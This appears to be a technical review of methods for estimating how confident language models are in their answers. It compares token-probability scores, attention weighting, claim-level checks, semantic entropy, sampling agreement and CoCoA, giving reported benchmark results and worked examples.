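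The minimum can also fail when an answer is only partly right. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) scores confidence in each claim of a long answer and then combines the scores. Taking the minimum instead of a simple average reduced the correlation with the answer's factual accuracy by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. Each answer's grade was the average over all its claims, so one false claim out of thirty in a biography lowered the grade only slightly, whereas one wrong comparison in a program can make it fail every test.

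## Choosing which tokens count

Most tokens in an answer could hardly be wrong. In "Mary Shelley was born in London in 1797", words like "was" and "in" would fit almost any sentence about a birth, while the name, the city and the year could each be false. In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) measured where the errors fell in 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. They used existing checks of individual facts to label each word or phrase as right or wrong. About 36% of numbers, 34% of common nouns and 31% of proper nouns were in a wrong phrase, compared with 12% of prepositions. Errors were also more common towards the end of a sentence, where the last six words were wrong 36% of the time, compared with 9% for the first six.

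A score that ignores the grammar words should therefore find errors more easily. But names and numbers often have low probabilities even when they are right, because many others would fit the sentence. Yeh and colleagues found that some uncertainty scores often flag named people and places simply because they are informative. A method therefore has to find the tokens that state facts and also separate doubt about those facts from doubt about everything else.

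### The first content token

A short factual answer often commits itself with its first word. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, use the model's uncertainty at that point as a score for the whole answer. Their software generates one answer by greedy decoding and skips any spaces, punctuation or prefix such as "Answer:" at the start. First-token confidence is the negentropy at the next position, the same score that Bouchard and colleagues computed for programs, taken over the K = 100 most probable tokens:

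1 − H / log K, where H is the entropy of their rescaled probabilities.

The score is 0.85 when two tokens, such as two names, have a probability of 0.5 each, and 0.50 when ten tokens have 0.1 each. It is therefore useful for ranking answers but is not the probability that an answer is right.

Gabriel and Wang tested the score on three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 factual questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA. They prompted the models to answer in as few words as possible. They compared first-token confidence with agreement by meaning, the share of ten sampled answers that mean the same as the greedy answer. The table gives AUROC.

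| Dataset | Model | Answers right | First-token confidence | Agreement by meaning | Gain significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 27% | 0.887 | 0.874 | No |
| PopQA | Mistral 7B | 25% | 0.842 | 0.775 | Yes |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 19% | 0.895 | 0.867 | Yes |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 0.794 | 0.778 | No |
| TriviaQA | Mistral 7B | 62% | 0.727 | 0.724 | No |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 52% | 0.772 | 0.741 | Yes |

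First-token confidence averages 0.820 and agreement averages 0.793. The gain was significant in only three of the six cases, so Gabriel and Wang describe their score as matching agreement. First-token confidence needs one generated answer instead of eleven, and it doesn't need the extra model that compares meanings. Asking the models to state their confidence as a number from 0 to 100 averaged 0.700, although it was the best method for Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA, by 0.002.

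One token can do as well as ten full answers. When answers are only a few words long, sampled answers that differ often do so at the first word, so sampling estimates a spread that the model has already computed at that position. Ten samples also allow only eleven possible agreement scores, so many answers tie. This may be why agreement on the first word alone reached only 0.752, well below the score computed from the first token's probabilities.

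Agreement still adds some information to first-token confidence. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.54 to 0.76, and a simple model that combined them raised AUROC by 0.021 on average. This gain, which Gabriel and Wang call small, is nearly as large as the 0.027 by which first-token confidence beats agreement. They also checked whether first-token confidence merely reflects answer length. On PopQA, its relationship with length almost disappeared once they accounted for whether the answer was right, but on TriviaQA a weak correlation of about −0.18 remained for Llama and Mistral.

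The study omits sequence probability and P(True), so it doesn't show that the first token is a better choice than the whole answer. For an answer of two or three tokens, the product of the probabilities may depend mostly on the first one anyway. The first token can also miss the uncertain part of an answer. When the possible answers are George H. W. Bush and George W. Bush, a model may assign a high probability to "George" and a lower one to what follows. The method doesn't skip articles either, so an answer such as "The Beatles" gets its score from "The".

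Gabriel and Wang warn that the score will miss falsehoods to which the model gives a high probability, and that the results may not hold for long answers, other languages, larger models or answers based on retrieved documents. They used only one value of K, and their grader was a Qwen model, which may have favoured Qwen's answers. The formula needs 100 probabilities per position, but many commercial interfaces return 20 or fewer.

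### Weighting tokens by relevance

A less drastic choice is to keep every token but give some more weight than others. If the weights w₁ to w_n add up to one, the confidence score is

w₁ log p₁ + … + w_n log p_n.

Weighting all tokens equally gives the logarithm of the length-normalised probability. Shifting Attention to Relevance (SAR), a 2023 method by Duan and colleagues, gives more weight to tokens whose removal changes the answer's meaning more. It removes one token at a time and uses a separate language model to measure the change.

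Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2024), in *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood*, object that deleting part of a word leaves a non-word, which can confuse the model that compares meanings. SAR also needs a separate comparison for every token, and it ignores the question, even though the same answer can respond to different questions. In "On July 20, 1969, Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon", the date matters most if the question was when the landing took place, and "landed on the Moon" matters most if the question was what Armstrong did that day.

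Contextualized Sequence Likelihood, or CSL, takes its weights from the model's own attention. At each position, a language model computes how strongly to draw on each earlier token, and it does this separately in many attention heads. CSL works as follows:

1. Put the question and the finished answer in a new prompt that asks the model whether the answer is correct.
2. Ignore the verdict, and record how much attention the last token of the prompt gives to each token of the answer.
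3. Repeat this for a set of graded answers, compute a separate confidence score from each head's attention, and keep the ten heads whose scores have the highest AUROC.
4. For a new answer, average the attention of those ten heads and rescale it to give weights that add up to one.

Suppose a model is asked where Armstrong landed and writes "Armstrong touched down on the Moon", with token probabilities of 0.90, 0.20, 0.99, 0.90, 0.99 and 0.95. The 0.20 is for "touched", which is only an unusual word choice. With equal weights, the score corresponds to a probability of 0.73. If "Moon" has a weight of 0.75 and each other token has 0.05, that probability rises to 0.88.

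Lin and colleagues tested CSL with three models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on three sets of questions. CSL had a higher AUROC than the sequence probability, the length-normalised probability and the single-answer form of SAR in all nine combinations of model and question set. Its gain over the length-normalised probability ranged from 0.008 to 0.056 and averaged 0.023. SAR gained only 0.004 on average, and on TriviaQA it did slightly worse than the sequence probability for all three models.

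The attention was useful even where the models judged their own answers badly. Lin and colleagues measured P(True) with a different prompt. For Mistral 7B on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, P(True) had an AUROC of only 0.52, while CSL reached 0.72. A model's attention can apparently pick out the relevant words even when the model cannot judge whether they are right.

CSL needs access to the attention values and a set of graded answers for choosing the heads. Heads chosen on CoQA still outperformed the length-normalised probability on the two other datasets, but the average gain fell from 0.029 to 0.012. Lin and colleagues wrote the prompt for question answering, so other tasks may need a new one. They note that the chosen heads sometimes emphasise words that a person wouldn't consider important.

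Later tests of SAR gave mixed results. Yeh and colleagues used it to score each word or phrase in their ChatGPT-written biographies, with probabilities from Llama 3 8B. SAR's AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.57 for plain token probability. However, the test includes words such as "he" and "on" and counts them as correct, so a method does better merely by giving grammar words low uncertainty. The probabilities also measure how well Llama could predict ChatGPT's text rather than its own.

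In *Unconditional Truthfulness*, Vazhentsev, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) tested SAR on whole answers, using the full version, which also compares several sampled answers. Its average PRR over eleven datasets was 0.26 for Llama 3.1 8B, below the 0.34 for plain sequence probability. SAR ranked slightly ahead of sequence probability for Qwen2.5 7B and behind it for Gemma 2 9B. Relevance weighting therefore seems to help with some answers and models, but it isn't a safe replacement for sequence probability.

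### Correcting for earlier mistakes

Even good weights can't correct a misleading probability, such as the high probability of "Shelley" after a mistaken "Percy". In an example from Vazhentsev and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B had to name the language with the most speakers that is not an official language of the United States. Its wrong answer began with "Spanish" and then repeated the wording of the question. Only the first token had a low probability, so the uncertainty score for the whole answer was just 0.06.

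Their method, trainable attention-based dependency or TAD, starts from the law of total probability. In a simplified model where each token is either right or wrong and depends only on the one before it,

P(right) = P(right | previous right) × P(previous right) + P(right | previous wrong) × P(previous wrong).

A language model's token probability corresponds to the first factor, because it is conditional on the text written so far. Suppose the first token has a 0.3 chance of being right, and the second has a 0.95 chance if the first is right and 0.05 if it is wrong. The second token's overall chance of being right is 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.32, far below the 0.95 the model assigns.

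The chance of being right after a mistake is unknown and has to be learned. In the first version of the work, Vazhentsev, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to estimate it from the attention between neighbouring tokens. They justified looking back only one step with the finding that Gemma 7B gave the most attention to the immediately preceding token in 76% of cases. The 2025 version drops this restriction and learns the corrected confidence directly:

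1. Have the language model answer a set of training questions, and grade each answer against a reference.
2. Give every token in an answer that answer's grade as its target.
3. Train a linear regression to predict the targets from the token probabilities alone.
4. Train a second regression that also uses the attention to preceding tokens and the confidence that the first regression gave those tokens. Looking back ten tokens generally worked better than one or two.
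5. Score a new answer from left to right, feeding each token's corrected confidence into the calculation for later tokens, and average the results.

This raised the uncertainty score for the answer about Spanish from 0.06 to 0.75. The table gives PRR for Llama 3.1 8B on some of the datasets, and the average over all eleven.

| Dataset | Sequence probability | Length-normalised probability | TAD |
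|---|---|---|---|
| XSum (news summaries) | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| MedQUAD (long medical answers) | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Average of all eleven | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.55 |

Much of this improvement comes from training on graded answers, which the two simpler scores don't use. The best of the other trained methods, which uses the model's internal activations, averaged 0.51. A version of TAD that predicted one score for the whole answer, without passing confidence from token to token, was 0.027 worse than the full method. The correction for earlier tokens appears to help, but it explains only a small part of the gap between TAD and the untrained scores.

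The advantage also shrinks on unfamiliar data. When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained TAD on several question-answering datasets and tested it on one they left out, its average PRR was 0.43, compared with 0.42 for sequence probability. The other trained methods fell to 0.32 or below. On summaries and translations, every method trained only on question answering did worse than sequence probability. TAD is therefore most useful when there are graded answers to the same kind of prompt to train on. It added about 5% to the running time, while the methods that need several sampled answers added more than 400%.

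Focus, an older method, makes a similar correction without training. It scores only key words, such as names and nouns, and adds a share of earlier tokens' uncertainty to that of each token that attends to them. In the test by Yeh and colleagues, Focus reached an AUROC of 0.78 on words and phrases, the highest of the five methods, though it too benefits from the grammar words in that test. They found that passing uncertainty forward reduced overconfidence late in a sentence but also flagged correct words that followed a doubtful one.

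TAD has a related limitation because it assigns every token in a wrong answer the same low target during training, including tokens that state true facts. It scores each token, but its training targets don't distinguish the wrong tokens in an answer from the correct ones.

### Scoring one claim at a time

Unlike a classifier's label, a generated biography can be partly right, with the correct birthplace but the wrong university. Readers can't tell from a single confidence score which sentence to check. The alternative is to split the answer into claims, each stating one fact, and score each claim from its own tokens.

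Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that a token probability mixes three kinds of uncertainty. The model may be unsure what to mention next, such as the year a person graduated or the subject they studied. It may be unsure how to word it. Or it may be unsure of the fact itself. Only the last of these suggests an error. Claim-conditioned probability, or CCP, tries to isolate it by comparing the chosen word only with alternatives that would keep or change the claim:

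CCP = probability of words that keep the meaning / probability of words that keep or contradict the meaning.

Suppose a model has written "She was a" and continues with "doctor".

| Next word | Probability | Effect on "She was a doctor" |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | 0.30 | Same meaning |
| physician | 0.15 | Same meaning |
| lawyer | 0.10 | Contradiction |
| nurse | 0.05 | Contradiction |
| devoted | 0.25 | Neither |
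| lifelong | 0.15 | Neither |

The probability of "doctor" is 0.30, but its CCP is (0.30 + 0.15) / (0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 0.75. The calculation excludes "devoted" and "lifelong" because they would begin a different claim.

To sort the alternatives, Fadeeva and colleagues replace the chosen word at each position with each of the ten most probable words in turn. A natural language inference model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, then compares each new text with the original. Grammar words automatically get a CCP of 1. A separate language model splits the answer into claims, and software matches each claim to the tokens it came from. The confidence of a claim is the product of the CCPs of its words.

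The test of CCP used biographies of 100 famous people, graded by an automatic fact-checker that consults Wikipedia. CCP's AUROC was 0.66 for Mistral 7B and 0.71 for Jais 13B, compared with 0.60 and 0.64 for the best of the other scores. CCP did less well on GPT-3.5, with 0.58 against 0.54, perhaps because OpenAI's interface returned only five alternatives per position. In a biography of Madonna, CCP flagged a false number of awards, while sequence probability flagged a true claim.

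The fact-checker agreed with human graders on only 77% of a sample of claims. When Fadeeva and colleagues used the human grades as labels instead, CCP's AUROC was 0.78 and the fact-checker's was 0.72. That comparison covers just 100 claims by one model, so it is weak evidence that uncertainty can replace looking things up. CCP added about 8% to the time taken to write and score the biographies, not counting the time to split them into claims.

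CCP has done less well in other tests. Yeh and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.57 on individual words and phrases, the same as plain token probability, although they again used Llama's probabilities for ChatGPT's text. Fadeeva and colleagues had criticised this kind of set-up because it measures one model's uncertainty about another's words. In Vazhentsev and colleagues' tests, CCP had an average PRR of 0.29 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.34 for sequence probability, but those tests graded whole answers, which CCP wasn't designed for. CCP also depends on the inference model's classifications, and a generating model that has learned a false fact can still give it a high CCP.

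### A benchmark with known answers

Grading errors make it hard to compare scores for single claims, because an automatic fact-checker may be wrong about the same claims that the score gets wrong. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, avoid the problem by using tasks with only one correct output. Their benchmark, called SALT, appeared in July 2026. Its main results cover more than 50 models and six tasks:

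- multiplying two matrices
- computing the Kronecker product of two matrices, another way of multiplying them
- predicting the output of a Python function
- deducing which statements are true from a set of logical formulas
- replacing each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner
- listing every word of a certain kind, such as animals, in a passage

Software generates new problems and computes their answers. It then divides each response into atoms, the smallest meaningful parts, and lines, which group several atoms. In a matrix, each number is an atom and each row is a line. An atom is correct only if it exactly matches the atom at the same position in the reference answer.

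Confidence scores were much better at ranking lines than atoms. AUROC for atoms was especially low when Amit and colleagues compared only atoms within the same response, at between 0.45 and 0.70 for many models. A score can separate easy problems from hard ones without helping a reader find the wrong number in a particular matrix, as Zenn and Geiping's results also suggested. Length may also make line scores rank better, since a longer line has more chances to contain an error and also has a lower product of probabilities.

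The sequence probability of a unit's tokens ranked both atoms and lines best. Token-probability scores were also consistently better than the confidence that models stated in words. Reasoning before answering, whether prompted or trained, made the models more accurate but lowered AUROC by a relative 23%.

SALT also gives direct evidence that errors spread. When 15% of the earlier atoms in a response were wrong, the next atom was right only about half the time. This could mean that hard problems produce many errors, so Amit and colleagues ran an experiment on the DNA task. They changed some of a model's earlier letters from right to wrong, or the reverse, and had it write the next letter again. Adding errors made the next letter less likely to be right, and removing errors made it more likely, but by less. The share of errors in the whole response so far mattered about twice as much as the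 share in the last ten letters.

These results support the idea behind TAD, that a token's confidence should depend on whether earlier tokens were right. They also suggest looking back further than TAD's ten tokens, at least for this task. Response length had a separate effect, but nearly all of it occurred within the first 67 atoms.

Strict matching by position probably makes the atom results look worse than a reader would judge them. If a model skips one letter of a DNA sequence and copies the rest correctly, most of the later letters count as wrong, though nothing about them should lower the model's confidence. Amit and colleagues tried a more flexible alignment, which affected the results on some tasks. The tasks also have no variation in wording and need little factual knowledge, so the results may not apply to an encyclopedia article or a medical answer.

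### Flagging invented names as they are written

Software usually can't split an answer into claims until the model has finished a sentence. But names, dates and citations have clear boundaries, so software can check them as they appear. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained detectors to do this. They had models write long answers full of specific details, and used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label each name, date or citation as supported or not. A human who checked a sample of 50 labels agreed with 84% of them.

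Their simplest detector is a linear probe. At each token, it multiplies the model's internal activations by learned weights and converts the sum into a probability that the token belongs to an invented item. An item's score is the highest probability among its tokens. This suits phrases such as "born in 2002", where only the last digits may be wrong. A stronger version also trains LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's own weights.

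The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. Obeso and colleagues also scored each item by its most suspicious token when they used token probabilities, so the first column is in effect the item's minimum token probability. Semantic entropy compares the meanings of several sampled continuations.

| Text | Token probability | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
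| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

All three uncertainty scores did much worse on long answers than on short ones, even though Obeso and colleagues had already selected the names and dates to score. Choosing the right tokens therefore solves only part of the problem, because their probabilities still reflect both the model's doubt about the fact and its doubt about what to mention. Token entropy can compete with the linear probe on short answers, scoring 0.94 to the probe's 0.92 for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA.

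The probes' results on long answers partly depend on the labelling, since the same automatic process labelled the training and test data. In a test with errors planted by Obeso and colleagues, that process found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the correct items. A probe that learned to reproduce some of the labelling mistakes would be scored as correct when it repeated them. The method can also miss errors in how real things are related, such as a real person paired with a real university they never attended.

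On LongFact, the best probe flags about 72% of invented items at a threshold that also flags 10% of correct ones. In an answer with 100 names and dates, 15 of them invented, it would flag about 11 of the invented ones and 8 or 9 of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping an answer as soon as any token scored too high and replacing it with "I don't know". Reducing errors by a worthwhile amount meant losing about half of the correct answers, which they consider too large a loss for practical use.

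A live detector must also react quickly. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) treats the start of an error as a change to be detected with as little delay as possible at a fixed rate of false alarms. Lowering the threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) reports that its monitor, which also uses the model's internal activations, reacted an average of 1.2 tokens after a factual error began. It caught 68% of the tokens in invented names and similar items, and 72% of the tokens it flagged were in such items. The other 28% were false alarms, so a system that stopped writing at each flag would often interrupt a correct answer.

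## Many wordings of one answer

A model can be sure of a fact and still unsure how to phrase it. Suppose two models have to name the capital of France, and their possible responses have these probabilities:

| Probability | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | "Paris" | "Paris" |
| 0.3 | "It's Paris" | "Lyon" |
| 0.2 | "The capital is Paris" | "Marseille" |
| 0.1 | "Lyon" | "Nice" |

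In both models, the most likely string has a probability of 0.4 and the entropy over strings is 1.28 nats (natural-log units), so neither number distinguishes them. But the first model gives the meaning "Paris" a total probability of 0.9, and its entropy over meanings is only 0.33 nats. The remaining 0.95 nats are uncertainty about wording. The second model's entropy over meanings is still 1.28 nats because all of its uncertainty is about the fact.

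### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy is the entropy over groups of answers that mean the same thing. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed it in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy* (2024). The calculation has five steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, often ten.
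2. Use a natural language inference model to test whether the answers entail each other, given the question.
3. Put answers that entail each other in the same group.
4. Estimate the probability P(c) of each group c, either by adding up the sequence probabilities of its answers or by counting them.
5. Compute the entropy, −Σ P(c) log P(c).

If nine of the first model's ten samples give the answer Paris and one gives Lyon, counting yields probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33. Counting needs only the text of the answers, not their token probabilities. Alternatively, one can add up the sequence probabilities of the distinct strings in each group. If the samples include "Paris", "It's Paris" and "Lyon" but not the longer sentence, the totals are 0.7 and 0.1. Rescaled to sum to one, they become 0.875 and 0.125, with an entropy of 0.38.

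With only ten samples, the result depends partly on luck. The first model has a 35% chance of naming Paris in all ten, which makes the counted entropy zero. It has a 39% chance of naming Paris in exactly nine. It has a 26% chance of naming Paris in eight or fewer, which makes the entropy at least 0.50. A question's rank can therefore change from one run to the next.

Long answers need an extra step because two biographies rarely mean exactly the same thing. According to Aichberger and colleagues, Farquhar's team broke each passage into factual claims and created questions for them, so that the method could compare short answers again.

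Semantic entropy measures uncertainty about a question, not about a particular answer to it. In the first model it is 0.33 whether the user sees "Paris" or "Lyon". In *Label-Confidence-Aware Uncertainty Estimation in Natural Language Generation*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used semantic entropy to predict whether the greedy answer was right. For two 7-billion-parameter models, AUROC averaged 0.73 when that answer also appeared among the samples and 0.58 when it didn't. They matched answers by overlapping words, so some of the answers counted as missing may have been there in a different wording.

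One correction compares the entropy of the samples with the probability of the greedy answer. It raised the average AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.67 to 0.77 over 22 combinations of model and dataset, and that of length-normalised entropy over strings, which ignores meaning, from 0.66 to 0.79. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from including the probability of the answer being scored, and little from grouping samples by meaning.

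### Agreement between samples

Agreement, the share of sampled answers that match the answer being scored, is a more direct way to score one answer. In the first model it should be about 0.9 for "Paris" and 0.1 for "Lyon". A graded version replaces the yes-or-no match with a similarity s between 0 and 1, which a separate model estimates. For an answer y* and M samples y₁ to y_M,

agreement = (s(y*, y₁) + … + s(y*, y_M)) / M.

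Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, found that comparing each sample with the scored answer worked better than averaging the similarity of every pair of samples. They also point out that if only identical strings count as similar, the expected agreement is exactly the sequence probability of y*, which is 0.4 for "Paris". If strings with the same meaning also count, the expected agreement is the probability of that meaning, 0.9.

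Agreement is a useful confidence score only if answers that a model repeats are more likely to be right. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) turned this assumption into formal, testable statements in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*. They found that it commonly held on eight datasets covering question answering, summarization and writing database queries.

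Sampling is a wasteful way to measure agreement on short answers. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, drew ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions from Gemma 3 4B. When the greedy answer was two to four tokens long, about 30% to 50% of the samples repeated an earlier one word for word. Counting those repeats only estimates a probability that the model has already computed. First-token confidence could replace ten sampled answers for a similar reason.

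Fadeeva and colleagues used beam search instead. At each step, beam search keeps the M most probable partial responses, so it ends with M different strings whose sequence probabilities are known. They weight each string by its share of the total probability:

wᵢ = p(yᵢ) / (p(y₁) + … + p(y_M)).

The agreement score is then the weighted average of the similarities. With M = 4, an ideal beam search on the first model would return all four strings and give "Paris" a score of exactly 0.9 every time. In practice, beam search misses some strings. Fadeeva and colleagues prove that beam search has a lower expected squared error than M random samples whenever its strings cover more than 1 − 1/(2√M) of the model's probability. For M = 10 this threshold is 84%, and beam search met it on 23% of the trivia questions.

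The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and beam search improved agreement even where coverage was lower. Three to five strings gave most of the benefit. The advantage over sampling became negligible for answers of about seven tokens or more, because long samples seldom repeat each other. Unlike plain agreement, beam search requires access to the model's probabilities.

### Meanings as classes

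Grouping answers by meaning recreates the classifier that Nakkiran and colleagues defined, in which each class is a meaning. Its highest class probability, 0.9 in the first model, corresponds to the maximum softmax probability, and semantic entropy is the entropy of its class probabilities. The list of meanings comes from the sampled answers instead of being fixed like an image classifier's labels.

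Nakkiran and colleagues found most base models well calibrated over meanings when the models answered directly. They prompted the models to answer in a word or short phrase, and separately in a full sentence, which allows many more wordings. Calibration was good in both cases. They tested the models' confidence in the most common meaning among the samples, which can differ from the meaning of the greedy answer.

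Researchers tested their theory that calibration depends on the model predicting how its answers will divide among meanings. They trained small LoRA adapters on Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to output that division directly from the question. The adapters had to predict what the model would answer, whether or not it was right. On school mathematics problems, the models whose adapters predicted the division best were also the best calibrated. A developer can therefore get some indication of whether a model's confidence is calibrated without graded answers.

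The theory also explains why base language models lack the overconfidence that Guo and colleagues found in image classifiers. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, whereas developers of image classifiers often train past that point.

These results hold only when the questions resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect good calibration on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite misconceptions that people often repeat. The samples also have to come from the model's unmodified distribution. Sampling the first model at temperature 0.5 would raise the share of answers naming Paris from 0.90 to 0.97, even though the model itself would be unchanged.

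The classes are well defined only if every answer belongs to exactly one of them. This is nearly true of numbers, dates and names. Nakkiran and colleagues used simple text rules to extract the final answer to most mathematics problems, and a language model to reduce other responses to a short standard form.

Answers that differ in detail are harder to group. Suppose a model is asked where Barack Obama was born, and answers "Honolulu" half the time and "Hawaii" the other half. "Honolulu" entails "Hawaii" but not the reverse, so a test that requires entailment in both directions puts them in separate groups, giving an entropy of 0.69 even though both answers are right. Accepting entailment in one direction would merge them. But "Hilo", another city in Hawaii, would then also match "Hawaii", so "Honolulu" and "Hilo" could end up in the same group even though they contradict each other.

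Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) also object in *Probabilities Are All You Need* that one sentence can belong to several groups. They add that it is unclear how the groups relate in meaning. Graded similarity avoids drawing a boundary, since "Honolulu" can partially match "Hawaii". But the resulting average is no longer the probability of a class, so there is less reason to expect it to be calibrated.

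### The case for a single sequence

Aichberger and colleagues argue that the probability of the likeliest sequence is enough, without samples or groups. The two measures of uncertainty in their theory, entropy and one minus the highest probability, can each apply to strings or to meanings, which gives four scores for the first model:

| Measure | Over strings | Over meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.28 | 0.33 |
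| One minus the highest probability | 0.60 | 0.10 |

They choose the score over strings in the bottom row because it is the easiest to estimate. To find the log-probability of the likeliest string to within ε, with a chance of failure of at most δ, it is enough to draw

N ≥ log(1/δ) / P_ε

samples, where P_ε is the total probability of all strings whose log-probability is within ε of the best. For the entropy over strings, the corresponding guarantee requires

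N ≥ (b − a)² log(2/δ) / (2ε²),

where a and b are the lowest and highest possible log-probabilities. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the first model needs 5 samples for the likeliest string and 15 for the entropy. If log-probabilities covered a range of 10, as they easily can in longer responses, the entropy would need 738. These are numbers that guarantee success, and fewer samples may do. Greedy decoding usually comes close to the likeliest string in a single run.

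The experiments used six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and three sets of questions, two factual and one mathematical. The entropy scores used ten samples per question. The probability of the greedy answer came first in 13 of 18 comparisons and had an average AUROC of 0.721, compared with 0.690 for semantic entropy and 0.707 for the version that counts samples. The next table separates the results by type of answer and by grader.

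| Answers | Grader | Semantic entropy from counts | Probability of greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short phrases | Word overlap | 0.807 | 0.826 |
| Short phrases | Language model | 0.709 | 0.720 |
| Full sentences | Language model | 0.606 | 0.617 |

The advantage of the greedy answer's probability is small, but it extends to full sentences, where uncertainty about wording should hurt that score most. The result for sentences is less secure than the average suggests. The greedy answer's probability did much better for the two pretrained Llama models, by 0.05 and 0.08, but the counting version of semantic entropy did better for three of the other four models. Both scores were poor at detecting errors in sentences.

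In the experiments, the choice of measure mattered more than grouping strings by meaning. Grouping raised the AUROC of entropy from 0.677 to 0.690, while replacing entropy with the highest probability, still over strings, raised it from 0.677 to 0.721. Aichberger and colleagues left the remaining combination, the highest probability over meanings, for later work because it needs several samples and so would not save computation. Of the four combinations, it is the only one that can be read directly as the chance that the answer is right.

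Nguyen and colleagues object that one sequence ignores other plausible responses. Their score, PRO, uses the K most probable of ten generated responses, with probabilities p₁ to p_K in descending order:

PRO = −log p_K − Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / p_K).

This is a lower bound on the entropy over strings, and with K = 1 it is the negative log-probability of the most likely response. For the first model, the bound is 0.92 with K = 1 and 1.21 with K = 3. PRO drops responses whose probability is below a threshold. Across five older models and three sets of questions, its average AUROC was 0.739, compared with 0.715 for the most likely sequence alone and 0.618 for semantic entropy.

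About two thirds of PRO's gain over the single sequence came from Llama 2 13B on two of the datasets. Nguyen and colleagues also tuned PRO's threshold for each model and dataset on about 100 examples, whereas the single-sequence score has nothing to tune. PRO would give the first and second models the same score because it doesn't compare meanings. Its results are therefore evidence for using more than one string, but not for grouping them by meaning.

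### CoCoA

CoCoA, short for Confidence and Consistency-based Approaches, combines the probability of an answer with its similarity to other samples. Vashurin and colleagues multiply the two corresponding uncertainty scores:

CoCoA = u(y*) × ((1 − s(y*, y₁)) + … + (1 − s(y*, y_M))) / M.

Here u(y*) is any uncertainty score based on token probabilities, such as the negative log-probability of the answer. For "Paris" in the first model, u is −log 0.4 = 0.92. If the samples match the model's probabilities exactly, their average dissimilarity to "Paris" is 0.1, so CoCoA is 0.09. In the second model, u is also 0.92, but the average dissimilarity is 0.6, so CoCoA is 0.55. An answer gets a high uncertainty score only if it is both improbable and unlike the other samples. Multiplying the two parts worked better than adding them.

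Vashurin and colleagues tested CoCoA on three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The tasks included answering trivia, multiple-choice and school mathematics questions, translating into English, and summarizing news in one sentence. The table gives PRR averaged over the three models, calculated only up to the point where half the answers are rejected.

| Score | Questions | Translation | Summaries |
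|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Agreement (average similarity) | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Sequence probability | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| CoCoA with sequence probability | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| CoCoA Light | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

CoCoA's combination of agreement and sequence probability beat either measure alone on every task. The gain was largest on translation, where a sentence can be worded well in many ways and each measure seems to catch errors the other misses. On summaries, agreement alone was nearly useless, and most of CoCoA's performance came from the sequence probability.

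Fadeeva and colleagues, several of whom also worked on CoCoA, later compared the same kinds of score on short answers. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 8B, with ten candidate answers per question. The table gives PRR for each type of model, averaged over the three models and six question sets.

| Score | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
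| Sequence probability | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Agreement (average similarity) | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| CoCoA | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Agreement, beam search | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| CoCoA, beam search | 0.54 | 0.37 |

On base models, agreement beat the sequence probability by a wide margin, which supports scoring by meaning and fills much of the gap left by Aichberger and colleagues. On tuned models, agreement from random samples had no advantage. Tuning may concentrate a model's probability on one answer, right or wrong, so that the samples differ too little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Results also varied between tuned models. For Gemma, agreement had a PRR of 0.21, compared with 0.29 for the sequence probability. CoCoA beat the sequence probability for all six models, so it is the safer choice for a model on which nobody has tested the scores.

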